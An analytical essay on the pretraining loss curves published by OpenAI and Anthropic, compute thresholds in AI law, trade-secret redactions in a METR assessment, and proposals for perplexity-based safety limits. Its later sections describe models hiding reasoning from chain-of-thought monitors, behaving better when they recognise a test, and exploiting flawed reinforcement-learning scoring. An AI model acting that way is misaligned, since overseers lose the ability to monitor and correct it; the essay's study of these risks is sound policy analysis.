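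The list has a 14-month gap before Mythos Preview, which a remark in the article helps to fill. 机器之心 says the last internal model's lead of 0.012 over Fable 5.2 is nearly as large as the fall in the whole year from mid-2024 to mid-2025. That would put Anthropic at roughly 0.267 in mid-2025.

Anthropic used its own code as the test text, according to oaoage. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that each company uses its own units. Anthropic's unit is probably something like nats per byte. If OpenAI's code has 300 tokens per 1,000 bytes, as in the earlier tokenizer example, its released models run from 0.296 to 0.228 nats per byte. Anthropic's run from 0.313 to 0.237, which is suspiciously close. But very repetitive code could also produce such low values per token, so the unit is only a guess.

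### Why the heights can't be compared

Even in the same unit, the two curves would not show which company has the better base model, because loss depends too much on the text being predicted. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had a 60% higher loss on mathematics exercises than on books. Two companies' codebases are more alike than exercises and books, but the converted values for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are only about 4% apart. A few more configuration files in one sample could easily produce that gap. Each company's models may also be better at predicting their own company's code, if they trained on public code by the same engineers.

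Larsen and colleagues note that in his post Pachocki himself names the difficulty of comparing laboratories as a challenge for his proposal.

oaoage's summary is that only the slopes can be compared, whereas Faisal's is that only the shapes can. Faisal's version is safer, because a slope has a unit too. From March 2023 to April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year and OpenAI's by about 0.021. These look like the same pace. But if Anthropic's unit is nats per byte, its 0.020 corresponds to about 0.068 per token, more than three times OpenAI's figure.

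Percentages seem to solve this, since the unit cancels. They have a different problem, which is the unknown irreducible loss. Suppose we want to know how much of the avoidable error each company has removed since March 2023. The answer depends almost entirely on what we assume about the unavoidable part:

| Models | Assumed irreducible loss | Removable loss | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Fable 5.2 | 0 | 0.313 to 0.237 | 24% |
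| | 0.10 | 0.213 to 0.137 | 36% |
| | 0.20 | 0.113 to 0.037 | 67% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | 0.913 to 0.761 | 17% |
| | 0.40 | 0.513 to 0.361 | 30% |
| | 0.60 | 0.313 to 0.161 | 49% |

Before irreducible loss is subtracted, Anthropic is ahead by 24% to 17%. If the irreducible loss is 0.10 for Anthropic's code and 0.60 for OpenAI's, subtracting it puts OpenAI ahead by 49% to 36%. No published estimate rules out either case, and the irreducible losses of the two codebases need not be similar.

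The capability scores in Kaplan's post also leave the ranking uncertain. Fable 5.2 scores 3 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on AECI, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

### What can be compared

Direction and timing survive all of these problems. So does the ratio between two slopes on the same curve. To see why, write a model's loss as

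$$L = k(c + R)$$

where $k$ depends on the unit, $c$ is the irreducible loss and $R$ is the removable part. The difference between two models is $k(R_1 - R_2)$, so $c$ drops out. Dividing one such difference by another removes $k$ as well. We can therefore ask how much faster each company's loss fell in 2026 than it had fallen before, provided that the company kept its test text and unit the same throughout.

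April 2026 is a convenient dividing point because both companies have a model at that date. For OpenAI, the table uses GPT-4, GPT-5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model. It places Fable 5.2 at its November release.

| Period | Anthropic, fall per year | OpenAI, fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2026 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| April to November 2026, released models | 0.022 | 0.149 |
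| April to November 2026, ending with the newest internal model | 0.043 | 0.199 |
| Ratio, released models | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Ratio, ending with the internal model | 2.1 | 9.4 |

On released models alone, Anthropic's loss fell hardly any faster after April than before. Dating Fable 5.2 to September raises the ratio to about 1.5. The ratio of 2.1 is somewhat inflated because it compares Mythos Preview at release with a model that was still internal. Mythos Preview must have existed inside Anthropic before April, and if it was ready two months earlier, this ratio also drops to about 1.5.

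However, the choice of April could hide an earlier bend. 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, and some of that turn may have come before April. METR's reading is also a little stronger than these ratios suggest. In an update to its November post, reported by Techkoll, METR writes that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

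Anthropic's loss also stood still, but only for eight months, across the three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025. The loss of OpenAI's main products barely changed for 33 months. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.027 a year before its pause and by about 0.025 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview.

The comparison suggests that a recovery from two stalled years, gw's explanation, accounts for OpenAI's curve better than AI-assisted research does. Anthropic's engineers rely heavily on Claude, but Anthropic's curve doesn't bend as sharply as OpenAI's. A ratio between 1 and 2 is consistent with some help from AI at both companies, but far too little to explain a factor of seven.

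The lead of each company's internal models over its products is another comparison that doesn't depend on units. Anthropic had an internal model at 0.238 in August, and no released Claude reached that level until Fable 5.2, one to three months later. OpenAI's internal model was a little over two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at METR's rate. The two leads are about equal, as far as one can tell from such short series.

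A third curve would help a lot, particularly from a company that had neither OpenAI's stall nor Anthropic's heavy use of Claude. 机器之心 mentions a call for Google to publish one, which suggests that Google had not done so by 5 December. Outsiders can measure open-weight models themselves, as Ivanov did.

### Training with less than 10²⁶ operations

On the day Kaplan's post appeared, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that people commonly overestimate the computation used to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), and many with considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning.

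A total of $10^{26}$ is about five times Epoch AI's estimate of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low totals. Published estimates of that progress make this believable. If efficiency triples each year, it grows 27-fold over the three years after GPT-4, far more than the fivefold increase in computation. At Patel and Han's slower rate of 1.9 times a year, it would grow about 7-fold, which is similar to the increase in computation.

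On Anthropic's curve, Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5.1, which came out a month earlier, even though Opus is the smaller class of model. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov takes this as a sign that Opus 5.5 benefited from new pretraining methods. He thinks Fable 5.2 is probably Fable 5 with more training. OpenAI's chart has no comparable pair because it leaves out the cheaper GPT-6 Sol.

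Nesov also points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Mythos and Fable could both be above $10^{26}$, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably is too. A claim about the frontier depends on the strongest models, so it would have helped if McCandlish had given a figure for each model.

Counting a single training run can also understate the computation needed to make a model. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's total would then leave out the computation used for the larger one, even though the smaller model could not have existed without it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

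### What this means for laws and treaties

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the $10^{26}$ threshold to decide which models count as frontier models and bring safety duties for their developers. If some of the leading Claude models are below it, a company could in principle build a very capable model without triggering those duties. Kaplan thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above $10^{26}$, as AI makes research more productive.

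IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the $10^{26}$ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 the company has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two values. He acknowledges that he can't see the competitors' data. The efficiency claim is flattering to Anthropic, but the company is using it to argue for a rule that would cover more of its own models.

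Lowering the computation threshold helps only for a while. If the computation needed for the same result falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress. If it falls by a factor of 1.9 each year, the same cut offsets about three and a half years. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

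A count of operations is also ambiguous unless the number format is given. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, faster and less precisely, with 8-bit ones, so the same count can represent different amounts of chip time. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about $3 \times 10^{26}$ 8-bit operations. After McCandlish's statement, he changed his guess to 16-bit training on half as much hardware.

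backslashN is more worried about international agreements. Many proposals assume that governments can watch the large computing clusters, and that anyone without such a cluster can't build a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would even make algorithmic advances public on that basis. If a frontier model takes less than $10^{26}$ operations, a smaller and less visible cluster may be enough, and published methods would make it more so. Another user in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

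Nesov is less alarmed because he considers the computation needed for the dangerous abilities rather than for a typical Claude release. He supposes that Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and that the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient. Reproducing Fable 5 would then still take $10^{26}$ operations, and a model as capable as Fable 5.2 would take more. He also expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run, now postponed to January 2027, to use about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, fifteen times the threshold in the two laws.

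## Why laboratories keep pretraining losses secret

Nesov has to guess how much computation Anthropic used because the leading companies stopped publishing most such figures around 2023. Before then, a paper on a new language model usually gave its size, its training data and its loss.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI published in January 2020, consists largely of loss curves and the constants fitted to them. Its two lead authors, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, later co-founded Anthropic. The GPT-3 paper followed in May 2020. It gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the share of each source in the training data, the total computation (about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations) and a formula for the loss:

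$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

Here $C$ is the training computation in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. According to the formula, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 10%. Before buying any chips, a rival could use the formula to estimate what a larger model would cost and how well it would predict text.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The technical report still included a chart of GPT-4's loss, but the chart gave computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's total. Google likewise withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 in 2023, after publishing both for PaLM in 2022.

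Developers of open models kept publishing their losses. As late as 2023, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues wrote in *Paloma* that evaluations of language models "commonly report perplexity" on held-out data. Most of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. In November 2025 the institute released its Olmo 3 models with the training data, the code and checkpoints from throughout training, so anyone can measure an Olmo 3 model's loss at many stages.

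Some companies are nearly as open. In July 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the full training loss curve of its Kimi K2 model. It also disclosed that the model uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. But Moonshot had less to protect, because it also released the base model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could have measured the loss.

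### What a rival can learn from OpenAI's curve

机器之心 writes that the leading laboratories long treated loss curves as their most sensitive research secret, because the curves reflect the quality of a company's data, architecture and algorithms. A competitor can learn a good deal from the 14 points in OpenAI's chart, especially by combining them with what it knows about its own models, though calling so small a chart a laboratory's most sensitive secret sounds exaggerated.

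From the curve, competitors can most easily learn which products share a base model. OpenAI plots o1 at the same point as GPT-4o, so a competitor can tell that o1's better reasoning came from later training. In September 2024, when o1 was new, this would have been very useful to a company deciding whether it needed a better base model before building its own reasoning model. By November 2026, every serious competitor had trained reasoning models and knew the answer.

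The dates of the stall and the recovery are also mostly of historical interest now. In 2024, a rival that knew OpenAI's loss was barely moving might have put more computing power into pretraining, hoping to overtake it. Or it might have decided that pretraining was no longer worthwhile and cut its budget, which would have been a mistake. Either way, it would have been using information that OpenAI had paid for and that outsiders knew only from rumours.

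The internal model's loss is a more current secret. Competitors normally learn how strong a model is at or shortly before its release, but they learned from OpenAI's chart in November that the company already had a base model with a log-perplexity 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. A rival planning a January launch could bring it forward, or delay it until its own model was stronger.

A rival can also estimate how fast OpenAI's research is improving its models by converting the difference in loss into effective compute. With the invented constants from the earlier scaling example, the step from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model corresponds to about 7 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.60, and 2.3 times if it is 0.40. The public can't narrow that range much. A large AI company has fitted scaling laws to its own code, so it can choose more realistic constants. It may also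 know roughly how many chips OpenAI has, from suppliers or from its own purchases, and can then estimate how much of the gain came from better methods.

The curve also shows that a large improvement was still possible. A research team whose loss has stopped falling doesn't know whether it has reached a limit of the technology or made poor choices. OpenAI's results make the second explanation more likely, which could persuade managers to fund another year of pretraining research. The fact that improvement was possible may be the most valuable information on the chart, and a company can use it without knowing OpenAI's methods.

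### What OpenAI still withholds

OpenAI did not publish the models' training compute, parameter counts, data or architecture. It did not release the test set either, so competitors can't measure their own models on the same code to find out whether they are ahead. Raschka still praised the chart as "great and rare transparency".

Without these details, a competitor learns that something worked but not what it was. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, have nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 was probably very large, but GPT-5.3-Codex could be a smaller model trained with better methods, another large model, or a model trained on more code. A company trying to copy the result would have to try all three approaches, which it was probably doing already.

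DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper shows how much more a company reveals when it publishes computation, model size and data along with losses. DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and reported the losses. The results implied that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and that roughly 20 tokens per parameter would give the best result for a fixed amount of computation. DeepMind confirmed this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, used about the same computation and did better on most tests. Any competitor could apply the rule to its next training run, whereas nobody can derive a comparable rule from OpenAI's 14 losses.

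Publishing the curve harmed OpenAI, but probably not very much. Mowshowitz thanks OpenAI for sharing the information at "a real cost to itself". He first wrote that METR had confirmed this, but a corrected copy attributes the confirmation to a METR employee, known online as Tenobrus, who was speaking personally. The Tenobrus post he quotes is about how valuable OpenAI's data are to the public and doesn't mention any harm to OpenAI.

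Pachocki writes that publishing the measurements "took some consideration" because they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan, at a competing laboratory, confirms that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

### METR's redactions

A dispute over an outside assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can withhold more than its pretraining losses. The assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published less than three weeks before OpenAI's curve and is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but did not ask to try the unreleased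 models itself. METR's description of the data, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes metrics on pretraining and the training computation used in each area.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

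Mowshowitz particularly regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI from speeding up research further. METR reported that it had found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration, but readers can't check its reasoning. Brinsa reports that METR itself thinks the redactions leave readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

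Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, strongly suspects that the unredacted assessment contains loss figures for Anthropic's models. He has no inside information, but thinks loss would be a natural metric for METR's question. His suspicion is reasonable because METR had pretraining metrics. If he is right, Anthropic may have published in December some of what it withheld in November, after OpenAI had published its own curve. Anthropic's judgement of how sensitive a loss curve is would then depend partly on whether its main rival has already released one.

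The published and private versions of a document can also give different impressions. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true value exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would also have been consistent with a factor of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close to 2 the company thought the speedup was.

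This mattered because a factor of 2 was close to a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How trade-secret law treats a loss curve

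In the United States, companies can protect information such as pretraining losses as a trade secret. The main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and California has a similar law. Under the federal act, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

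A company does not have to register a trade secret, and the protection has no fixed term. The law protects against theft, bribery, breach of a duty of confidence and similar conduct, but not against independent discovery or reverse engineering. If Google reached the same loss as OpenAI with methods it had found itself, OpenAI would have no trade secret claim.

An unpublished loss curve probably meets both conditions. OpenAI can limit access to its internal results and bind its staff to confidentiality, and Pachocki's remark about competitors supports the claim that the figures had value while they were secret. The flat part of the curve could qualify too. The official commentary on the model act behind California's law says that a trade secret can have value "from a negative viewpoint", for example when long and expensive research proves that a process won't work. A rival would have wanted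 to know in 2024 which of OpenAI's attempts to improve pretraining had failed. However, a rival could learn little about which attempts those were from a loss figure alone, so a court might not think the figure worth much on its own.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that someone who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. OpenAI published the 14 values, so it can never reclaim them as trade secrets, though it keeps its rights in the methods behind them. This permanent loss is one reason for a company to hesitate before it publishes anything. A company keeps its rights when it shares information confidentially, so Anthropic could show METR its training metrics without giving up its rights in them.

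California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets large frontier developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the documents it requires them to publish. These documents are a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when a developer releases a new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

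The law doesn't require developers to disclose pretraining losses, so OpenAI could have kept the curve private indefinitely. If a developer cited a loss figure in a required document, it could probably redact the figure as a trade secret. The duty to explain redactions is useful, but METR voluntarily did something similar in November, and readers learned only that important evidence existed, without learning what it was.

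SB 53 also protects certain employees who report to the authorities a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An unusually steep loss curve might worry the person who sees it, but it would be hard to fit into that category because by itself it is a sign of successful research. Staff who published the curve without permission could face a lawsuit.

### Stated and unstated motives

Competition is the best-documented motive. OpenAI gave it as a reason in 2023, when Ilya Sutskever told *The Verge* that it mattered more than safety at the time, although he expected this to change. The House of Commons' business committee asked Anthropic for the complete METR assessment in November, and the company's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter dated 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She called the redacted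 material "highly commercially sensitive" and wrote that it could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that McCandlish had defended the redactions on similar grounds when the assessment came out.

Another stated reason for secrecy is the fear of speeding up a race, but this is hard to separate from commercial competition. When Anthropic says that a disclosure could accelerate other developers, it may mean that it would lose customers to them, or that everyone would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less time for safety work. The second reading fits its chief executive's public call in September for the industry to slow down. The same redaction serves both purposes, so we can't tell from the stated reason which mattered more, though White put the commercial point first.

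The fear makes more sense for METR's redacted evidence than for a loss curve. Details of which techniques worked would directly help another company catch up. A curve could speed up a race only by changing what rivals believe, for instance if they saw a steep fall in OpenAI's loss and decided to spend more on pretraining. That could happen, but the leading companies already take pretraining seriously and probably need little persuading.

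The third possible motive is concern about how a flat curve would look to investors and the public. This is an inference, because no company has given it as a reason. From March 2023 to December 2025, OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.025 while the company raised enormous sums on the promise of rapid progress. An investor who saw that part of the curve without knowing about reasoning models or cheaper inference might have concluded that progress had stopped. Anthropic had a similar incentive to keep its losses secret in autumn 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story about the METR assessment, report that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market listing in history.

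The timing of OpenAI's post fits this motive, since the company published the curve only after it had turned steeply downward. But OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 in February 2025, when it would have been a good answer to press reports that the company's progress was slowing. And Anthropic published its own curve in December, although its released models' loss had fallen much more gently than OpenAI's. Concern about appearances may have played some part, but a general habit of secrecy explains most of the record without it.

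### What outsiders could not see

The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders missed a large change while it was happening. Cotra and Denain could measure the sevenfold acceleration two days after OpenAI published its data. Before that, nobody outside the company could have measured it from public information, and the main capability indices showed no corresponding break. If OpenAI had published each model's loss at release, the public could have seen the acceleration by August, at least three months earlier than it did. OpenAI's researchers could see it even before then.

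Three months is a long time when the trend changes within a year. Chan and Huamani note that information about the technology and its risks has come mainly from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. A government that learns of an acceleration only after a company chooses to publish it has less time to respond and can't know what the companies left out.

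Public benchmarks reveal some accelerations. Epoch AI found the April 2024 acceleration from public test scores alone, and OpenAI's loss curve would not have shown it. But benchmark scores are usually published only for released models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. That argument fails when internal models are included. He gives an estimate of about 1.9 times the earlier pace with the newest internal models, up from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

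Policy researchers have had to work from even weaker evidence. The January 2025 draft of *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to better AI. It said growing evidence suggested that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". OpenAI's losses would have seemed to confirm this, because they had barely moved since GPT-4, but GPT-4.5 came out the following month with a clearly lower loss. The curve alone could therefore have misled readers as badly as the rumours did, by making a decision to build cheaper models look like a technical limit. Readers would also have needed the models' sizes or training computation, which are the figures that a competitor would most like to have.

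A company could instead publish its losses after a delay. The shared base model of GPT-4o and o1 was a useful secret in 2024 and is hardly worth protecting now, so a one-year delay would remove most of the commercial harm, but it would also remove much of the public benefit. Outsiders need recent points to tell whether AI progress is speeding up, and under a one-year rule OpenAI's entire 2026 acceleration would still have been secret in December. Since the loss doesn't reveal methods, three months would be a better compromise.

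Confidential disclosure makes more sense than publication for more sensitive evidence. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, argued for it in his reply to White the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have reason to keep commercial material from the public, but argued that it could still show the material in confidence to a committee that has to judge the risks. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

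Byrne's argument is stronger. A parliamentary committee doesn't train models, so giving it the full assessment would accelerate other developers only if the contents leaked. That is a real risk, but the company could reduce it by letting a few members and advisers read the text in a secure room, without handing over a copy. Most MPs would need expert help to understand a technical document full of training metrics. White had already conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne asked for the confidential copy by 11 December.

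## Why OpenAI published, and whether the number can serve as a shared limit

No law required OpenAI to publish its losses, and competitors could learn from them. Pachocki writes that the concern about competitors "is outweighed by the urgency of establishing shared safety measures across the industry". The disclosure was also partly an answer to a competitor. In his post, the word "shared" links to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown.

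On 6 September, 11 weeks before OpenAI released the curve, Pachocki made a similar case in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. His earlier argument makes OpenAI's stated reason fairly believable, even if the timing also suited the company.

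Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. According to Mowshowitz, Altman also connected it to the White House Accords, in which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Altman had earlier said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. By that principle, OpenAI could name a loss at which it would stop on its own while it waits for the others.

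### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki's proposal is only a few sentences long, and Manheim quotes it in full. He wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. An industry standard would set the first limit and state what developers must achieve before going beyond it. Further limits would follow in the same way. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate new models and how to look for holes in their safety arguments, by the time anyone first uses the models.

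Pachocki's one example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. In his September essay, Pachocki gives three reasons the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

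The third reason is the best argument for a limit based on loss. Although a base model's loss is a poor guide to the finished product's overall abilities, it may be a decent guide to how much the product can do without writing out its reasoning, an ability that a chain-of-thought monitor can't detect.

As Stanciuc notes, Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. He mentions the window from 0.68 to 0.70 in the same paragraph but doesn't call it the limit. He also doesn't say what the other measurements are, who would check them, or whether a company would cross the limit by training a model, using it internally or releasing it. He is just as vague about the milestone. His essay suggests monitors with direct access to a network's internals but doesn't say how reliable they would have to be.

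Manheim reports that when people raised problems with the idea, three OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal. That is reasonable for a first post, but a limit at 0.70 would need agreement within about two months, because at METR's faster rate OpenAI would have a successor to its internal model at that level by early February 2027.

Kaplan says laboratories could adopt the plan "individually". He may have chosen the word because competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

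### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

His second is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have to meet a target for it. As 机器之心 reports the argument, developers have many legitimate choices that affect the loss, and a limit would give them a reason to prefer the ones that raise it, so they would not need to cheat.

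One such choice is when to reduce the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the weights. A company could postpone part of the usual reduction at the end of pretraining until after the official measurement, and so report a higher loss. It could also add other training objectives, or use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of predicting one token after another. Or it could do nothing as the format of the test text became less like that of its training data.

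In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be as able as any other model. In a milder case, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 learns to reserve 3% of its probability at every step for a meaningless token. Every correct token then gets 97% of its former probability, and the log-perplexity rises by $-\ln 0.97 \approx 0.03$, to 0.73. That increase cancels more than two months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace, and later training could quickly reverse it.

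An auditor would notice a meaningless token but would find it much harder to object to an unusual learning-rate schedule. Neither customers nor staff use the loss itself, so a worse value barely harms the company. Kaplan argues that capability scores are safer because a company could lower them only by making its product worse or by lying.

A developer can also lower a model's capability score by giving it less time or fewer tools in the test, and Kaplan's own comparison used different configurations for Claude and OpenAI's models. But customers will find out what a released model can do, which makes an understated capability score easier to expose than a misreported loss, since they will never learn the true loss. Models that a company uses only internally don't get this check.

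Commenters disagreed about how serious the problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thought a company could surely raise its perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Manheim considered perplexity harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, though he accepted that a company could easily sabotage its result on a known dataset. Kaplan's examples support Stein-Perlman's view, because they require neither sabotage nor knowledge of the dataset.

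Auditors could counter some of these tricks by training each base model a little further with a standard recipe and recording the lowest loss it reaches. This would undo both the meaningless token and the delayed learning-rate reduction. But they would need access to the weights, and the method would not work for a model that doesn't predict the next token.

### The shift to reinforcement learning

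Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI development more dangerous. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, using smaller and cheaper base models. They could also continue pretraining under another name by moving ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage.

Kaplan thinks strong base models are easier to align because they generalise better from alignment training. As evidence, he published scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that had entered later training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

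| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

Even without that problem, the scores would not be enough to answer the question, because they compare strong and weak base models that went through later training at the same time. Under a limit, a developer would choose between a strong base model with moderate reinforcement learning and a weaker one with enough additional reinforcement learning to make it equally capable. Anthropic would need to train and audit such a pair.

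Kaplan's argument from experience is more convincing. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or scored practice tasks. If a task's scoring is flawed, heavy training can teach the model to exploit the flaw and to pursue high scores in general. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

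Pachocki has described much the same danger as Kaplan. He wrote in September that a model may start out with thoughts that seem aligned, but that enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to bend them to reach the goal. It is therefore odd that he names only a pretraining measure. The "other measurements" in his proposal would have to cover the damage that reinforcement learning can do to alignment.

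Kaplan acknowledges the opposite risk, that stronger base models hide more of their reasoning. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. Kaplan replies that monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor, and on balance he considers it riskier to limit pretraining without also limiting reinforcement learning.

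His reply only partly addresses the concern. A better monitor can judge a model's actions more accurately, but it can't read reasoning the model never wrote. It would have to detect a harmful plan from the actions alone, possibly quite late.

A limit might also slow progress less than its supporters hope. Ivanov concludes from his result for open-weight models that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Companies would probably shift money and researchers to later training, making the slowdown smaller. Ivanov notes that halving the speed would still be better than nothing and might even be the right amount. But if Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, the remaining progress would be the riskier kind.

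### Loss as an early warning

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, since a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He also thinks loss reflects a model's ability far better than training computation does, because algorithms have improved so quickly. Tenobrus, the METR employee, similarly argued in a personal comment quoted by Mowshowitz that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently, which a limit on computation would miss.

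Using loss as a warning would also weaken the incentive to manipulate it. A company that has to stop at 0.70 could gain months by reporting 0.73. If 0.70 only triggers extra testing, the company gains much less by misreporting.

Kaplan would have companies track loss alongside measures of what it doesn't capture: the finished model's capability score, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. The research measures already exist in part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

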